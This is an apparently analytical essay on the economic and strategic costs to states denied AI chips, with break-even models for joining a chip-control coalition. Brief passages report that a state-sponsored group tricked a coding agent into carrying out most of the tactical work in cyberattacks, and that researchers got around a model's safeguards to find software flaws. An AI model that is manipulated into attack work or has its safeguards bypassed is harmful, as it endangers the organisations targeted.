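A country can also use AI services that run on chips abroad. The location of the chips makes little economic difference to a hospital that wants summaries of patient records, as long as it can legally send the data. These services are also becoming cheaper. Barhoumi and colleagues cite a fall of more than 99% in the price of using certain frontier models.

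Foreign services are a less secure substitute than open models, because the provider or its government can withdraw them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the US government briefly required Anthropic in 2026 to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used of the two on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. A coalition that withheld services as well as chips would remove this substitute, but open models that had already been downloaded would keep working.

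### Good models and too few chips to run them

DeepSeek, like Moonshot, has lacked the chips to serve everyone who wants to use its models. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) describes new restrictions that users reported in November. Some users reached a daily limit in less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the maximum length of a single input to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations that had been inactive for more than a week.

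*The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) discusses these limits alongside the US rule on rented chips. The rule can hardly have caused them, because Washington announced it only a day before Yicai's report. The limits are better evidence of a shortage that already existed, partly because of rising demand. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) reports an analysis that found restricted access to high-end chips to be the biggest cost burden for Chinese AI services.

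The delay calculation leaves this shortage out. A simple way to include it is to assume that AI's contribution to output depends on the computing power available for inference, raised to some power *a*. If a ban leaves a country with a third of the inference capacity it would have had, and AI would have raised output by 3.5% with full access, then

loss of output = 3.5% × (1 − (1/3)^*a*).

- If *a* is 0.1, the loss is 0.4% of output, or $73 billion a year for an economy of $20 trillion.
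- If *a* is 0.3, the loss is 1%, or about $200 billion.
- If *a* is 0.5, the loss is 1.5%, or about $300 billion.

These exponents are guesses. A low exponent means the uses a country gives up are worth little, which is plausible if companies ration well. For example, DeepSeek restricted non-paying users, whose use is probably worth less on average than that of its business customers. But many people and small companies learn what AI can do for them through free services, so limiting free use may slow adoption later.

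Even with the lowest exponent, the eventual loss from running less AI is larger than the 0.26% from a nine-month delay. The loss builds up gradually because it is a share of what AI has added so far. After two years, when AI would have added 0.7% to output, an exponent of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.2%. In the third year, this loss overtakes the one from the delay. A coalition that lasted a decade would therefore probably do more economic damage by limiting how much AI a country can run than by delaying its best models.

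### Models of wider technology decoupling

Economists have also modelled what China would lose if the United States cut back trade and technology links in general. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) represents US export controls as a tax on American exports to China in six industries, including chemicals, machinery and electronics. In the model, a 30% tax reduces China's real income by 0.39%, and a 100% tax reduces it by 0.82%. The United States loses about 0.06% in both cases, partly because its companies have smaller markets and do less research.

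In this model, nearly all of China's loss comes from slower technological progress, because countries learn from the goods they import. When Ma and colleagues hold technology fixed, China's loss falls to 0.03% or 0.04%. They estimated the strength of the learning effect from patents, and found that 10% more trade between two countries goes with about 3% more citations of each other's inventions.

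In *Impact of Technological Decoupling between the United States and China*, Jinji and Ozawa (2024) estimate a similar total loss for China using a different method. Their harshest bilateral scenario reduces each country's openness to the other's technology by 80% and raises trade costs in sensitive industries by 20%. Both countries lose about 0.41% of their welfare, a measure based on consumption. For China, the trade restrictions alone reduce welfare by 0.27%, compared with 0.13% for the technology restrictions alone. They also cite a model by Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers in which a split between eastern and western blocs reduces welfare by as much as 12%, although the loss is small if trade doesn't spread knowledge.

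*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models AI more directly, as a kind of capital that countries accumulate more slowly when the world economy splits up. Moderate fragmentation, roughly the level since 2022, costs 0.42% to 1.02% of lifetime consumption. The cost depends on whether AI complements workers or replaces them, which the paper leaves open.

Several of these results are close to the 0.25% from the delay calculation, but only by coincidence. AI chips are a small part of the industries that Ma and colleagues study, which also include plastics and electrical equipment. Their data end in 2019 and Jinji and Ozawa's are from 2016, so neither model includes the productivity gains that make AI chips valuable now. Both models treat restricted AI chips only as a small part of trade in ordinary goods.

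The restrictions also differ. A 100% tax doubles the price of an import, whereas sellers in China were asking five to six times the American price for B300 servers in late November 2026. The link between trade and knowledge is also hard to apply to chips. Importing a machine may teach a manufacturer how to build a better one, but a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip benefits mainly from using it for computation. These estimates are therefore more relevant to a coalition that restricts high-technology trade in general, and they are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the cost of losing AI chips.

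### States that make no AI chips

China can replace some of the chips it loses, but most countries make none. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a classification that divides countries into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips only for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A Compute South country that could no longer buy or rent chips would keep using its existing ones until they wore out. A Compute Desert country would have no chips to use, and better algorithms wouldn't help it run large models, because they only multiply the computing power a country already has.

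How much such a country loses depends mostly on what else the coalition withholds.

| What the coalition withholds | What companies can still use |
|---|---|
| Chips | Rented chips, foreign AI services and open models |
| Chips and rented computing | Foreign AI services, and open models that run on existing hardware |
| Chips, rented computing and AI services | Only open models that run on existing hardware |

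In the first case, a country mainly loses control over its data and the chance to build its own data centres. Its companies can still use good models, so the effect on national income is probably small. In the second case, companies can no longer train models or run large open ones themselves, but most businesses don't need to. The third case would take away most of what AI can do for the economy, leaving only what small models can do on phones and ordinary computers.

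The IMF's scenario suggests that, after ten years, halving access would cost an emerging economy with an output of $1 trillion about $10 billion a year in the high case, and roughly $3 billion in the low case if the loss shrinks in proportion. If losing all access cost twice as much as losing half, the high-case loss would be about $20 billion, out of a potential gain of about $30 billion. The remaining $10 billion would presumably come from trade with countries that still had AI.

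Poorer countries lose less in this model because it multiplies access by exposure and preparedness. A country with few office workers and unreliable internet can't gain much from AI, so it loses less when others withhold access. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) measured exposure in 141 countries and found that it was 50% higher in Europe and Central Asia than in sub-Saharan Africa. The paper's measure also predicted AI use across countries in data from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

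Some evidence suggests that exposure and preparedness affect growth as well as use. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025) compares growth across 16 industries in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023. Knowledge-intensive industries gained most, especially in well-prepared countries. But few companies had adopted generative AI by 2023, so some of the pattern may have other causes, such as the recovery from the pandemic. The study also doesn't test whether access affects growth.

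A government can make up for some lost access by preparing its economy better for AI. In another of the IMF's scenarios, emerging and low-income regions raise their preparedness to the level of the best country in their group, which would increase their productivity gains by 18% to 26%. With access still at 0.5, they would get about 60% of the original gain instead of 50%. Preparation can't replace access, however, and it increases what a country would lose from being cut off in future. The World Bank (2026) warns that countries without the physical, digital and institutional foundations for AI may fall behind.

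The model may understate the loss for countries that depend on exports. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that robots could reduce the advantage of cheap labour and bring factories back to rich countries. In the IMF's 2025 model, AI also makes services in advanced economies cheaper and weakens their currencies, which helps their exporters compete. An excluded country could therefore lose customers to foreign companies that use AI, even if few of its own companies would have used it.

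Losses can also reach a country through its workers abroad. Murugan and colleagues give the example of Tajikistan, which has below-average exposure of its own but receives remittances from Russia worth 37% of its GDP. If Russia's economy grew more slowly because it lost access to AI, Tajikistan would probably suffer too.

Countries that supply AI hardware have more to lose in the short term. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the IMF's growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. The productivity gains from using AI were still mostly in the future. If a coalition also stopped buying hardware from non-members, a country like Malaysia could lose income it already earns.

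## The strategic cost of having fewer chips

Unlike income, security depends mainly on how a state compares with its rivals. If AI doubles the output of a state's cyber defenders but quadruples that of a rival's hackers, the state may end up less secure, although it has lost no income.

The strategic harm from a short delay therefore depends on how rivals use their lead. By the earlier estimate, a nine-month delay would cost China about 0.25% of its output each year. The same delay might not harm its security at all if no rival uses its lead, but it might do great harm if a rival uses those months to break into China's military networks and stay there.

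### Time without a capability

One measure of the loss is how many months a rival has a capability that the state lacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared it to "a fully automatic Gatling gun". According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), with the model Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

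An attacker can use the same ability to find unfixed flaws. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites a report that the US National Security Agency used Anthropic's technology to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If American hackers gained hidden access that way, they would keep it until Chinese defenders found it, so the damage could continue even after China had an equally good model.

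In June, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai predicted that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. That would be up to eight months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos, a slightly longer lag than the six to seven months for open-weight models in cybersecurity in October.

The British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives some idea of what such a lag means. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. If attempts are independent, ten by K3 have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), about the same as a single attempt by the best model. A state could make up for a weaker model by making ten times as many attempts, though defenders would have more chances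 to notice. But in the test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, and extra attempts may not have helped.

China's loss is smaller than these results suggest, for two reasons. First, its companies and agencies use a lot of foreign software, so they benefit when developers elsewhere fix it, as China Books Review's *Before parity* points out, though this doesn't protect the software China writes for itself. Second, Chinese hackers have used American models. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

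### How many agents a state can run

Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the main American advantage is total computing power, even if Chinese models are equally good. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build a flagship product, but not in large numbers. Heim thinks of AI agents as virtual employees, and expects that a country with ten times the computing power could employ about ten times as many.

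The number of agents a state can run at once is

agents = word-fragments its chips produce per second ÷ word-fragments each agent needs per second.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025 could produce about 500 million tokens (fragments of text) a second, or 147 per chip. This assumes they run Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on demanding agent work, with 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. At 35 tokens a second per agent, one chip supports about four agents.

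The next table applies this rate to two states that have the same model but a tenfold gap in chips.

| | Leading state | Excluded state |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for inference | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Agents at once | 4.2 million | 420,000 |
| Time to finish a job of 10 million agent-days | 2.4 days | 24 days |
| Agents for cyber defence, with 5% of chips | 210,000 | 21,000 |

The excluded state has no capability lag, but it takes ten times as long to check the same amount of software. It could match the leader's 210,000 cyber agents by assigning half of its chips to cyber work. It would then have 210,000 agents left for everything else, while the leader would have 4 million.

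The ratio between the two states is more reliable than the number of agents, because the number depends on how the agents are used. With short inputs of 8,000 fragments, the same chips could produce 40 times as much output. Each chip could also serve more agents, because agents spend some of their time waiting for other programs.

A tenfold gap in computing power is somewhat high for the United States and China. According to a chart in the RAND commentary, the United States has 77% of the world's computing power and China has 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but they were still four to eight months behind in 2026. The ratio may understate the gap in capacity to run agents, because newer chips are especially good at running them. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their eight-bit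 computing power grew 2.6-fold. A state that got no new chips that year would have seen its share of the world's capacity to run agents fall by 78%, and its share of eight-bit computing power fall by 62%.

Nobody has measured how much security a state gains from more agents. The first 20,000 probably find the most obvious flaws, and the next 200,000 may add much less.

### Whether a lead compounds

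A lead could also grow by itself. If AI speeds up AI research, the state with more chips can run more research agents and experiments, build better models, and use those to do more research. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power turns into an advantage in algorithms in this way.

The strength of this effect depends on how much more productive researchers become when their models improve. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raised research productivity by at least 15%, progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. They roughly estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, though it seems to be rising.

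In early 2026, the best closed models led the best open ones by eight points on average. If each point raises researchers' productivity by 9%, a lead of that size would make them about twice as productive (1.09^8 ≈ 2.0). At 15% per point, they would be about three times as productive. The advantage would be smaller if researchers in the trailing state could use the leader's models.

This feedback doesn't necessarily make the lag longer. If two states had equal chips and researchers but one started eight months late, it would follow the same path eight months behind. But if progress accelerates, those eight months represent a larger difference in capability. An eight-month lag equaled about nine ECI points at the frontier's earlier pace of 14 points a year, and about 17 at the pace of April to November 2026. A shortage of chips would also lengthen the lag, because the trailing state would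 do research more slowly.

AI research is using more and more computing power. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. The figure also measures usage, which may be rising much faster than the number of discoveries the researchers make.

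China could still concentrate enough chips to compete in research for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference. That is 60% of ChinaTalk's estimate of all of China's computing power a few months later. If Beijing gave one developer most of the country's chips, that developer could match the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but other Chinese companies would have little left. OpenAI's computing power was also growing about fourfold a year.

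### How much armed forces need

Many military uses of AI need few chips. Epoch AI estimates that one rack of 72 GB200s could serve Kimi K2.6 to more than 11,000 users at once if their requests were short, which is enough for a large headquarters. Drones and missiles have to use small processors anyway. Hacking can also be cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt at a simulated attack cost about £65, so 10,000 attempts would cost about £650,000.

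Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that armed forces need tested and certified models more than they need the newest ones. Graylin cites reports that the United States planned recent operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 20 months old. The US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security work. If Chinese models are seven months behind, China's forces could field an equivalent model first, provided they approved it in less than five months. Graylin believes Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, but gives no figures.

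Anthropic expects governments to deploy new targeting or hacking capabilities within weeks. It doesn't give typical deployment times, and it has a commercial interest in controls that hold back Chinese competitors. Graylin has spent decades helping American companies build technology businesses in China. The US military's slow certification is good evidence about routine use, but a government could shorten it in an emergency, and intelligence agencies may already move faster.

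A government can also reserve scarce chips for its priorities. One per cent of China's computing power is about 28,000 H100e, enough to run roughly 47,000 agents at the rate in the earlier example. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national computing network that Beijing launched in 2022 to distribute work among eight regional hubs. One of the network's data-centre clusters is at Horinger, where Huawei has its large site.

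A state that reserves chips for its army reduces its security loss but loses more income, because its companies have fewer chips. An analyst estimating both losses therefore can't count the same chips as available to both the army and companies.

Open models reduce the loss further, since any government can download one that is only months behind the best models. But those months still make a large difference in tasks such as exploiting software flaws.

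### Whether being first is decisive

The largest estimates of the strategic harm assume that the first state to build a sufficiently powerful AI will stay ahead. CSIS reports that some strategic planners believe the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". If they are right, a delay of a few months could hurt a state more than any loss of income.

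CSIS compares the competition to nuclear deterrence, in which the weaker side doesn't need as many weapons as the stronger one. It expects China to keep up for a time by concentrating its chips, but to fall behind once a single frontier model requires millions of them, perhaps by 2030. The prediction that China will fall behind looks less certain now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 operations to train.

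Graylin replies that AI has no finish line and that rivals soon copy each advance. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. To make a lead of a few months permanent, a state would have to use it in an all-out attack and risk devastating retaliation. This is a good objection to the idea that a lead lasts automatically, but it is weaker against quieter uses of a lead, such as planting hidden access in a rival's networks, which might not provoke a war.

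Forecasts of the size of the lead also vary. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028, despite stealing American algorithms and model weights. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened chip controls and stopped distillation. The earlier lag formula gives about 18 months for a similar case, which makes Anthropic's range plausible but doesn't confirm it.

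Little of the evidence on strategic cost consists of direct measurements, as the next table shows.

| Estimate | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| K3 completes one simulated attack in ten, the best models six or seven | Measurement, on an artificial network |
| OpenAI researchers' use of agents doubles monthly | Measurement of use, with a fitted trend |
| One chip runs about four demanding agents | Calculation from a model fitted to speed tests |
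| Research productivity rises 9% per ECI point | Rough calculation from engineers' reports |
| The United States leads by 3 to 6 or 12 to 24 months in 2028 | Forecasts that assume different policies |
| The first state to reach general intelligence stays ahead | Judgment |

None of these estimates measures security. To put a price on the loss, a government would also have to judge how likely a rival is to use its lead and how much harm that would do.

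### The risk of losing access later

A state with access to chips or models may still worry that the supplier will cut it off. The brief US licence requirement for foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models showed how fast that can happen. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 applied worldwide, including in allied countries, and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

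On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days. Other countries probably lost little directly, because Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order and its other models were still available. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Several other models that Anthropic tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

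The precedent matters more than the 18 days. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the United States had previously applied export controls to the chips that train AI, but never to a model. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote use of software was not one. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its security commitments. A foreign hospital or ministry controls neither condition. Some European lawmakers called this power to reimpose restrictions a "kill switch".

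The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI instead. They could keep using any open models they had already downloaded, but *Sovereign by necessity?* cautions that Beijing could restrict future Chinese models too.

Spending on satellite navigation gives some idea of how much governments will pay to avoid depending on another state. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, an American ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. They also had commercial reasons, so not all of that spending was meant to avoid dependence.

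The risk of a later cut-off makes access less valuable:

value of access = value of secure access × (1 − chance of a cut-off) − cost of insurance.

Suppose secure access is worth $50 billion a year to a state, but the state sees a 20% chance of losing access in any given year and spends $5 billion a year on alternatives. If it gets no benefit in a year when it is cut off, access is worth $35 billion a year on average, so its exclusion penalty is $35 billion instead of $50 billion. The penalty would be smaller still if a sudden cut-off did more damage than never having had access, for example because a hospital relied on a model that stopped overnight.

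## When the loss is large enough to make joining pay

A government will join a coalition to avoid chip denial only if it would lose more from being excluded than from joining. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) used a model of 15 countries and regions to work out when a similar condition holds for climate policy.

### How a climate club attracts members

A country pays for its own emissions cuts, but most of the benefit goes to other countries, so each government gains by leaving the cuts to others. In Nordhaus's club, members agree on a minimum price for emitting carbon dioxide, such as $25 a ton. They also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

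The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it doesn't depend on how much carbon went into the goods. Duties based on carbon content would give countries little reason to join. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such duties would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

The following example shows the choice facing the United States when all other high-income countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. The figures are annual, in 2011 dollars.

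| | No tariff | 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| United States joins | −$1.2 billion | +$35.5 billion |
| United States stays out | +$7.0 billion | −$8.6 billion |
| Gain from joining | −$8.2 billion | +$44.1 billion |

Without a tariff, joining raises the American cost of cutting emissions by $11.6 billion and reduces climate damage in the United States by only $3.4 billion, a net cost of $8.2 billion. The tariff raises the net benefit of joining by $52.3 billion. Of this, $15.6 billion is the penalty for staying out. The other $36.7 billion is what the United States gains as a member by taxing imports from the remaining non-members, because a large buyer's tariff forces foreign sellers to accept lower prices. With the penalty alone, joining would still pay, but by $7.4 billion instead of $44.1 billion.

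Nordhaus tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. No country joined without a tariff.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all join | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2% to 3% |
| $25 | 18% | 2% to 3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5%, for at least 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% doesn't bring in every region |

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises much faster than the price. In a simplified version of the model, doubling the cut in emissions quadruples its cost. The penalty for staying out doesn't rise with the carbon price, so many countries prefer to pay it. With few members left to charge the tariff, the penalty also weakens. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it required too much of its members.

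These results depend on generous assumptions. Nordhaus assumes that non-members wouldn't retaliate because governments would change trade law to prohibit it, and his model covers only one period. Other models can give very different answers. Bourany (2024) found that the best club would include every country except Russia, with a carbon price of $100 and a 50% tariff on non-members.

### What changes when the penalty is a loss of chips

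The size of the penalty is much less certain with chips than with tariffs. Nordhaus's results hardly changed when he varied the optimal tariff rate (the rate that is best for the country charging it) over a sixfold range. The earlier estimates of what a nine-month delay would cost China run from $5 billion to $450 billion a year. Some agreements would be worth joining at the top of that range but clearly not at the bottom.

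The penalty also varies more from state to state than a general tariff does. A tariff affects any country that exports, though not equally. Across the 40 combinations of carbon price and tariff above zero, Canada joined in 88% of cases, China in 63% and South Africa in 45%. Losing chips hardly affects a country that uses little AI, and the effect on a country that makes its own chips shrinks each year as its industry improves. Early climate-club models did not need to account for a shrinking penalty because they considered a single period, as Nordhaus noted in *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021).

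Unlike a tariff, withholding chips also costs the coalition money. In the American example, most of the incentive to join came from what members gain by taxing outsiders. A chip coalition gives up sales instead, so nearly all of the incentive has to come from the penalty on outsiders.

One advantage of chips over tariffs is that a few countries can impose the penalty. A small climate club buys only a small part of a non-member's exports, so its tariffs have limited effect. A chip penalty would need only the countries that control the supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists these as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

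### Proposals that withhold chips from non-members

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country might have to license large training runs, the companies that run them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

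The proposal could make both bans a condition of certification. Normally a government has to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and it is tempted to leave that to others. If the bans are already in every member's law, the punishment takes effect unless governments act to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one key market left, others could follow.

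The import ban is more like a climate club's tariff than the chip ban is. It would hurt a state that sells AI products abroad even if that state made all its own chips, so it would remain partly effective as domestic substitutes improved.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. An international agency would check how each country regulates frontier AI, and members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed could get access later by complying. Belfield argues that stockpiling wouldn't protect a country for long, because new generations of chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive.

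Belfield says a country that is cut off might smuggle chips, develop algorithms that need less computing power, or make its own chips. In 2024 he considered smuggling fairly insignificant and thought self-sufficiency was years or decades away. His view of domestic chips has held up well so far, but smuggling has since grown too large to dismiss.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the means of making them. The draft also offers access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining, and proposes economic sanctions against states that need more pressure.

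Chip denial in this draft is meant mainly to stop outsiders from building dangerous AI, and it would give them less reason to join than in the other two proposals. Members couldn't use their chips to train better models than they already had, so an outsider would lose less by going without. An outsider with enough chips of its own might even overtake them. However, the draft also restricts research into more efficient algorithms and better chips, which would slow the progress that makes denial less effective.

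In arguing for withholding chips, none of the three proposals estimates how much an excluded state would lose; each assumes the loss is large. Whether it is large enough to make joining worthwhile depends on what each agreement demands. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists proposals that would regulate training above thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The restriction that applies above the threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence above 10^24 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about four times that many operations to train, so a ban would prevent Chinese companies from training even a model that needed as much computation as R1.

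A government's concern about AI risk reduces its net loss from joining, just as avoided climate damage does in the American example. If it believes its restraint makes a catastrophe much less likely, joining may be worthwhile even without a penalty for staying out. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the risks. Chip denial matters most for governments that are less worried, or that expect others to keep AI safe without their help.

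### The break-even cost of joining

To decide whether to join, the government has to compare the total cost of joining with the total loss from staying out. A single year's loss is a poor guide because both the agreement and the exclusion could last for decades.

Suppose that exclusion costs a state L in the first year. The loss grows at a rate g as AI becomes more valuable, and shrinks at a rate d as the state finds ways to do without the chips. The government also discounts future losses at a rate r. At a discount rate of 5%, a loss of $105 next year counts the same as a loss of $100 now. Seen from today, the loss in year t is then

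L × e^(−(r + d − g)t).

Adding up all future years gives the most that a government should be willing to pay, in total, to join:

break-even cost = first-year loss ÷ (discount rate + erosion rate − growth in AI's value).

The next table applies this to the earlier estimate that a nine-month delay costs China 0.25% of its output, or $50 billion a year for a $20 trillion economy. The discount rate is 5%.

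| Erosion rate | Growth in AI's value | Break-even cost, share of one year's output | For a $20 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | $1 trillion |
| 20% | 0% | 1% | $200 billion |
| 20% | 15% | 2.5% | $500 billion |

These are one-off costs. If joining costs the same amount every year, as inspections might, the break-even annual cost is the total multiplied by the discount rate. That gives $50 billion, $10 billion and $25 billion for the three rows. But a limit on training would probably cost more each year as AI became more valuable, so the break-even cost in the first year would be lower.

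The formula works only if the denominator is positive, meaning that the discount and erosion rates together exceed the growth rate of AI's value. Otherwise the total has no limit, and an analyst has to choose a period, such as ten years. When the denominator is small, slight changes in these rates change the result a lot. In the last row, raising the growth rate of AI's value from 15% to 20% doubles the break-even cost to $1 trillion.

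### What determines the erosion rate

Domestic chips are the main source of erosion for China, but they won't reduce the loss steadily. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the lag formula and the earlier projections of Huawei's output imply that the delay due to denial would rise from about six months in 2026 to 11 in 2028, then fall to between two and four in 2030. The erosion rate averages 10% to 23% over those four years, but a constant rate understates the break-even cost because the loss nearly doubles before it falls.

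If algorithms improve at a steady rate for everyone, a state without chips stays the same number of months behind. The delay shrinks only if progress speeds up. For example, if effective compute grew 30-fold a year instead of 15-fold, a given chip shortage would cause a delay about 20% shorter. Better algorithms also reduce the loss, even if the delay stays the same, when a cheap model becomes good enough for most of what the country needs.

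Faster algorithmic progress would probably also make AI more valuable. If AI's annual contribution to China's output rose from 0.35%, the International Monetary Fund's high case, to 1% over five years, the value at stake would grow by about 21% a year, roughly cancelling a 20% erosion rate. Whenever AI's value rises faster than the erosion rate, the yearly loss grows, even as the state gets better at doing without the denied chips.

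The 0.25% also leaves out the loss from running less AI, which in one of the earlier examples grows by 0.1% of output each year. With 20% erosion and a 5% discount rate, the total is

0.1% ÷ (0.05 + 0.20)² ≈ 1.6% of one year's output.

For China, that would add very roughly $300 billion to the $200 billion from the delay.

### Three kinds of state

The table below compares China with a wealthy state that imports all its chips and a poorer state that uses little AI. It includes only the loss from delay.

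| | China | Wealthy importer | Poorer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual output | $20 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| First-year loss | 0.25% | 0.35% | 0.017% |
| Erosion rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Break-even cost if AI's value stays constant | $200 billion | $35 billion | $170 million |
| Break-even cost if it grows 15% a year | $500 billion | $45 billion | $220 million |

The first-year losses are based on the International Monetary Fund's forecasts and an assumed nine-month delay. For the poorer state, they are based on the low forecast and the assumption that only a quarter of AI's contribution depends on having the latest models. The erosion rates are assumptions. In the last row, the formula doesn't work for the wealthy and poorer states because AI's value grows too fast, so their figures cover only the first ten years.

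The wealthy importer is the most promising target for a chip coalition. It has no domestic chip industry to fall back on, so its loss lasts, and it can give up more relative to its size than China can. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent limits on chip access. The estimate of the importer's loss assumes that the coalition also withholds AI services. If the coalition withheld only chips, the loss might be close to zero unless the country had planned to sell computing power itself.

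How much these importers gain by joining depends heavily on whether China joins. If it did, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, an excluded state would have nowhere else to buy advanced chips. If China stayed out, it could eventually sell Huawei's chips to excluded states. Huawei couldn't meet demand in China in 2026, but an importer that expected this to change by 2030 would have less reason to accept burdensome terms.

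The poorer state would lose very little by staying out, but joining might also cost it little. It has no frontier AI companies to restrain, and Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could do the monitoring for countries that want it. The trade ban could cost it more. If China were uncertified, the state might have to stop importing Chinese goods that contain AI, which could easily cost more than the $170 million it would gain from access to chips. The coalition would then need to offer aid or free AI services as well.

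China's case is different because the United States already denies it the best chips. The coalition can't threaten to take them away, so it has to offer to restore access, and Beijing has to believe that the offer will last. If there is a chance each year that the supplier will end access for good, that chance is added to the denominator of the formula. With 20% erosion and a 20% annual chance of losing access,

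0.25% ÷ (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20) ≈ 0.56% of output, or about $110 billion.

The risk nearly halves the $200 billion that secure access would be worth. It matters even more if China has to make most of its concessions at the start, for instance by revealing where its data centres are, which it couldn't undo if the agreement collapsed. China would also have good reason to keep subsidising Huawei as insurance, at further expense.

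Some enforcement tools would make the offer harder to trust. Belfield suggests that advanced chips could include remote enforcement. If a supplier could disable installed chips from abroad, a cut-off would take away China's existing computing power as well as future deliveries. Belfield also lists controls shared by several parties, which might reassure China more if it were one of them.

### Beijing's refusals and Chinese companies' payments

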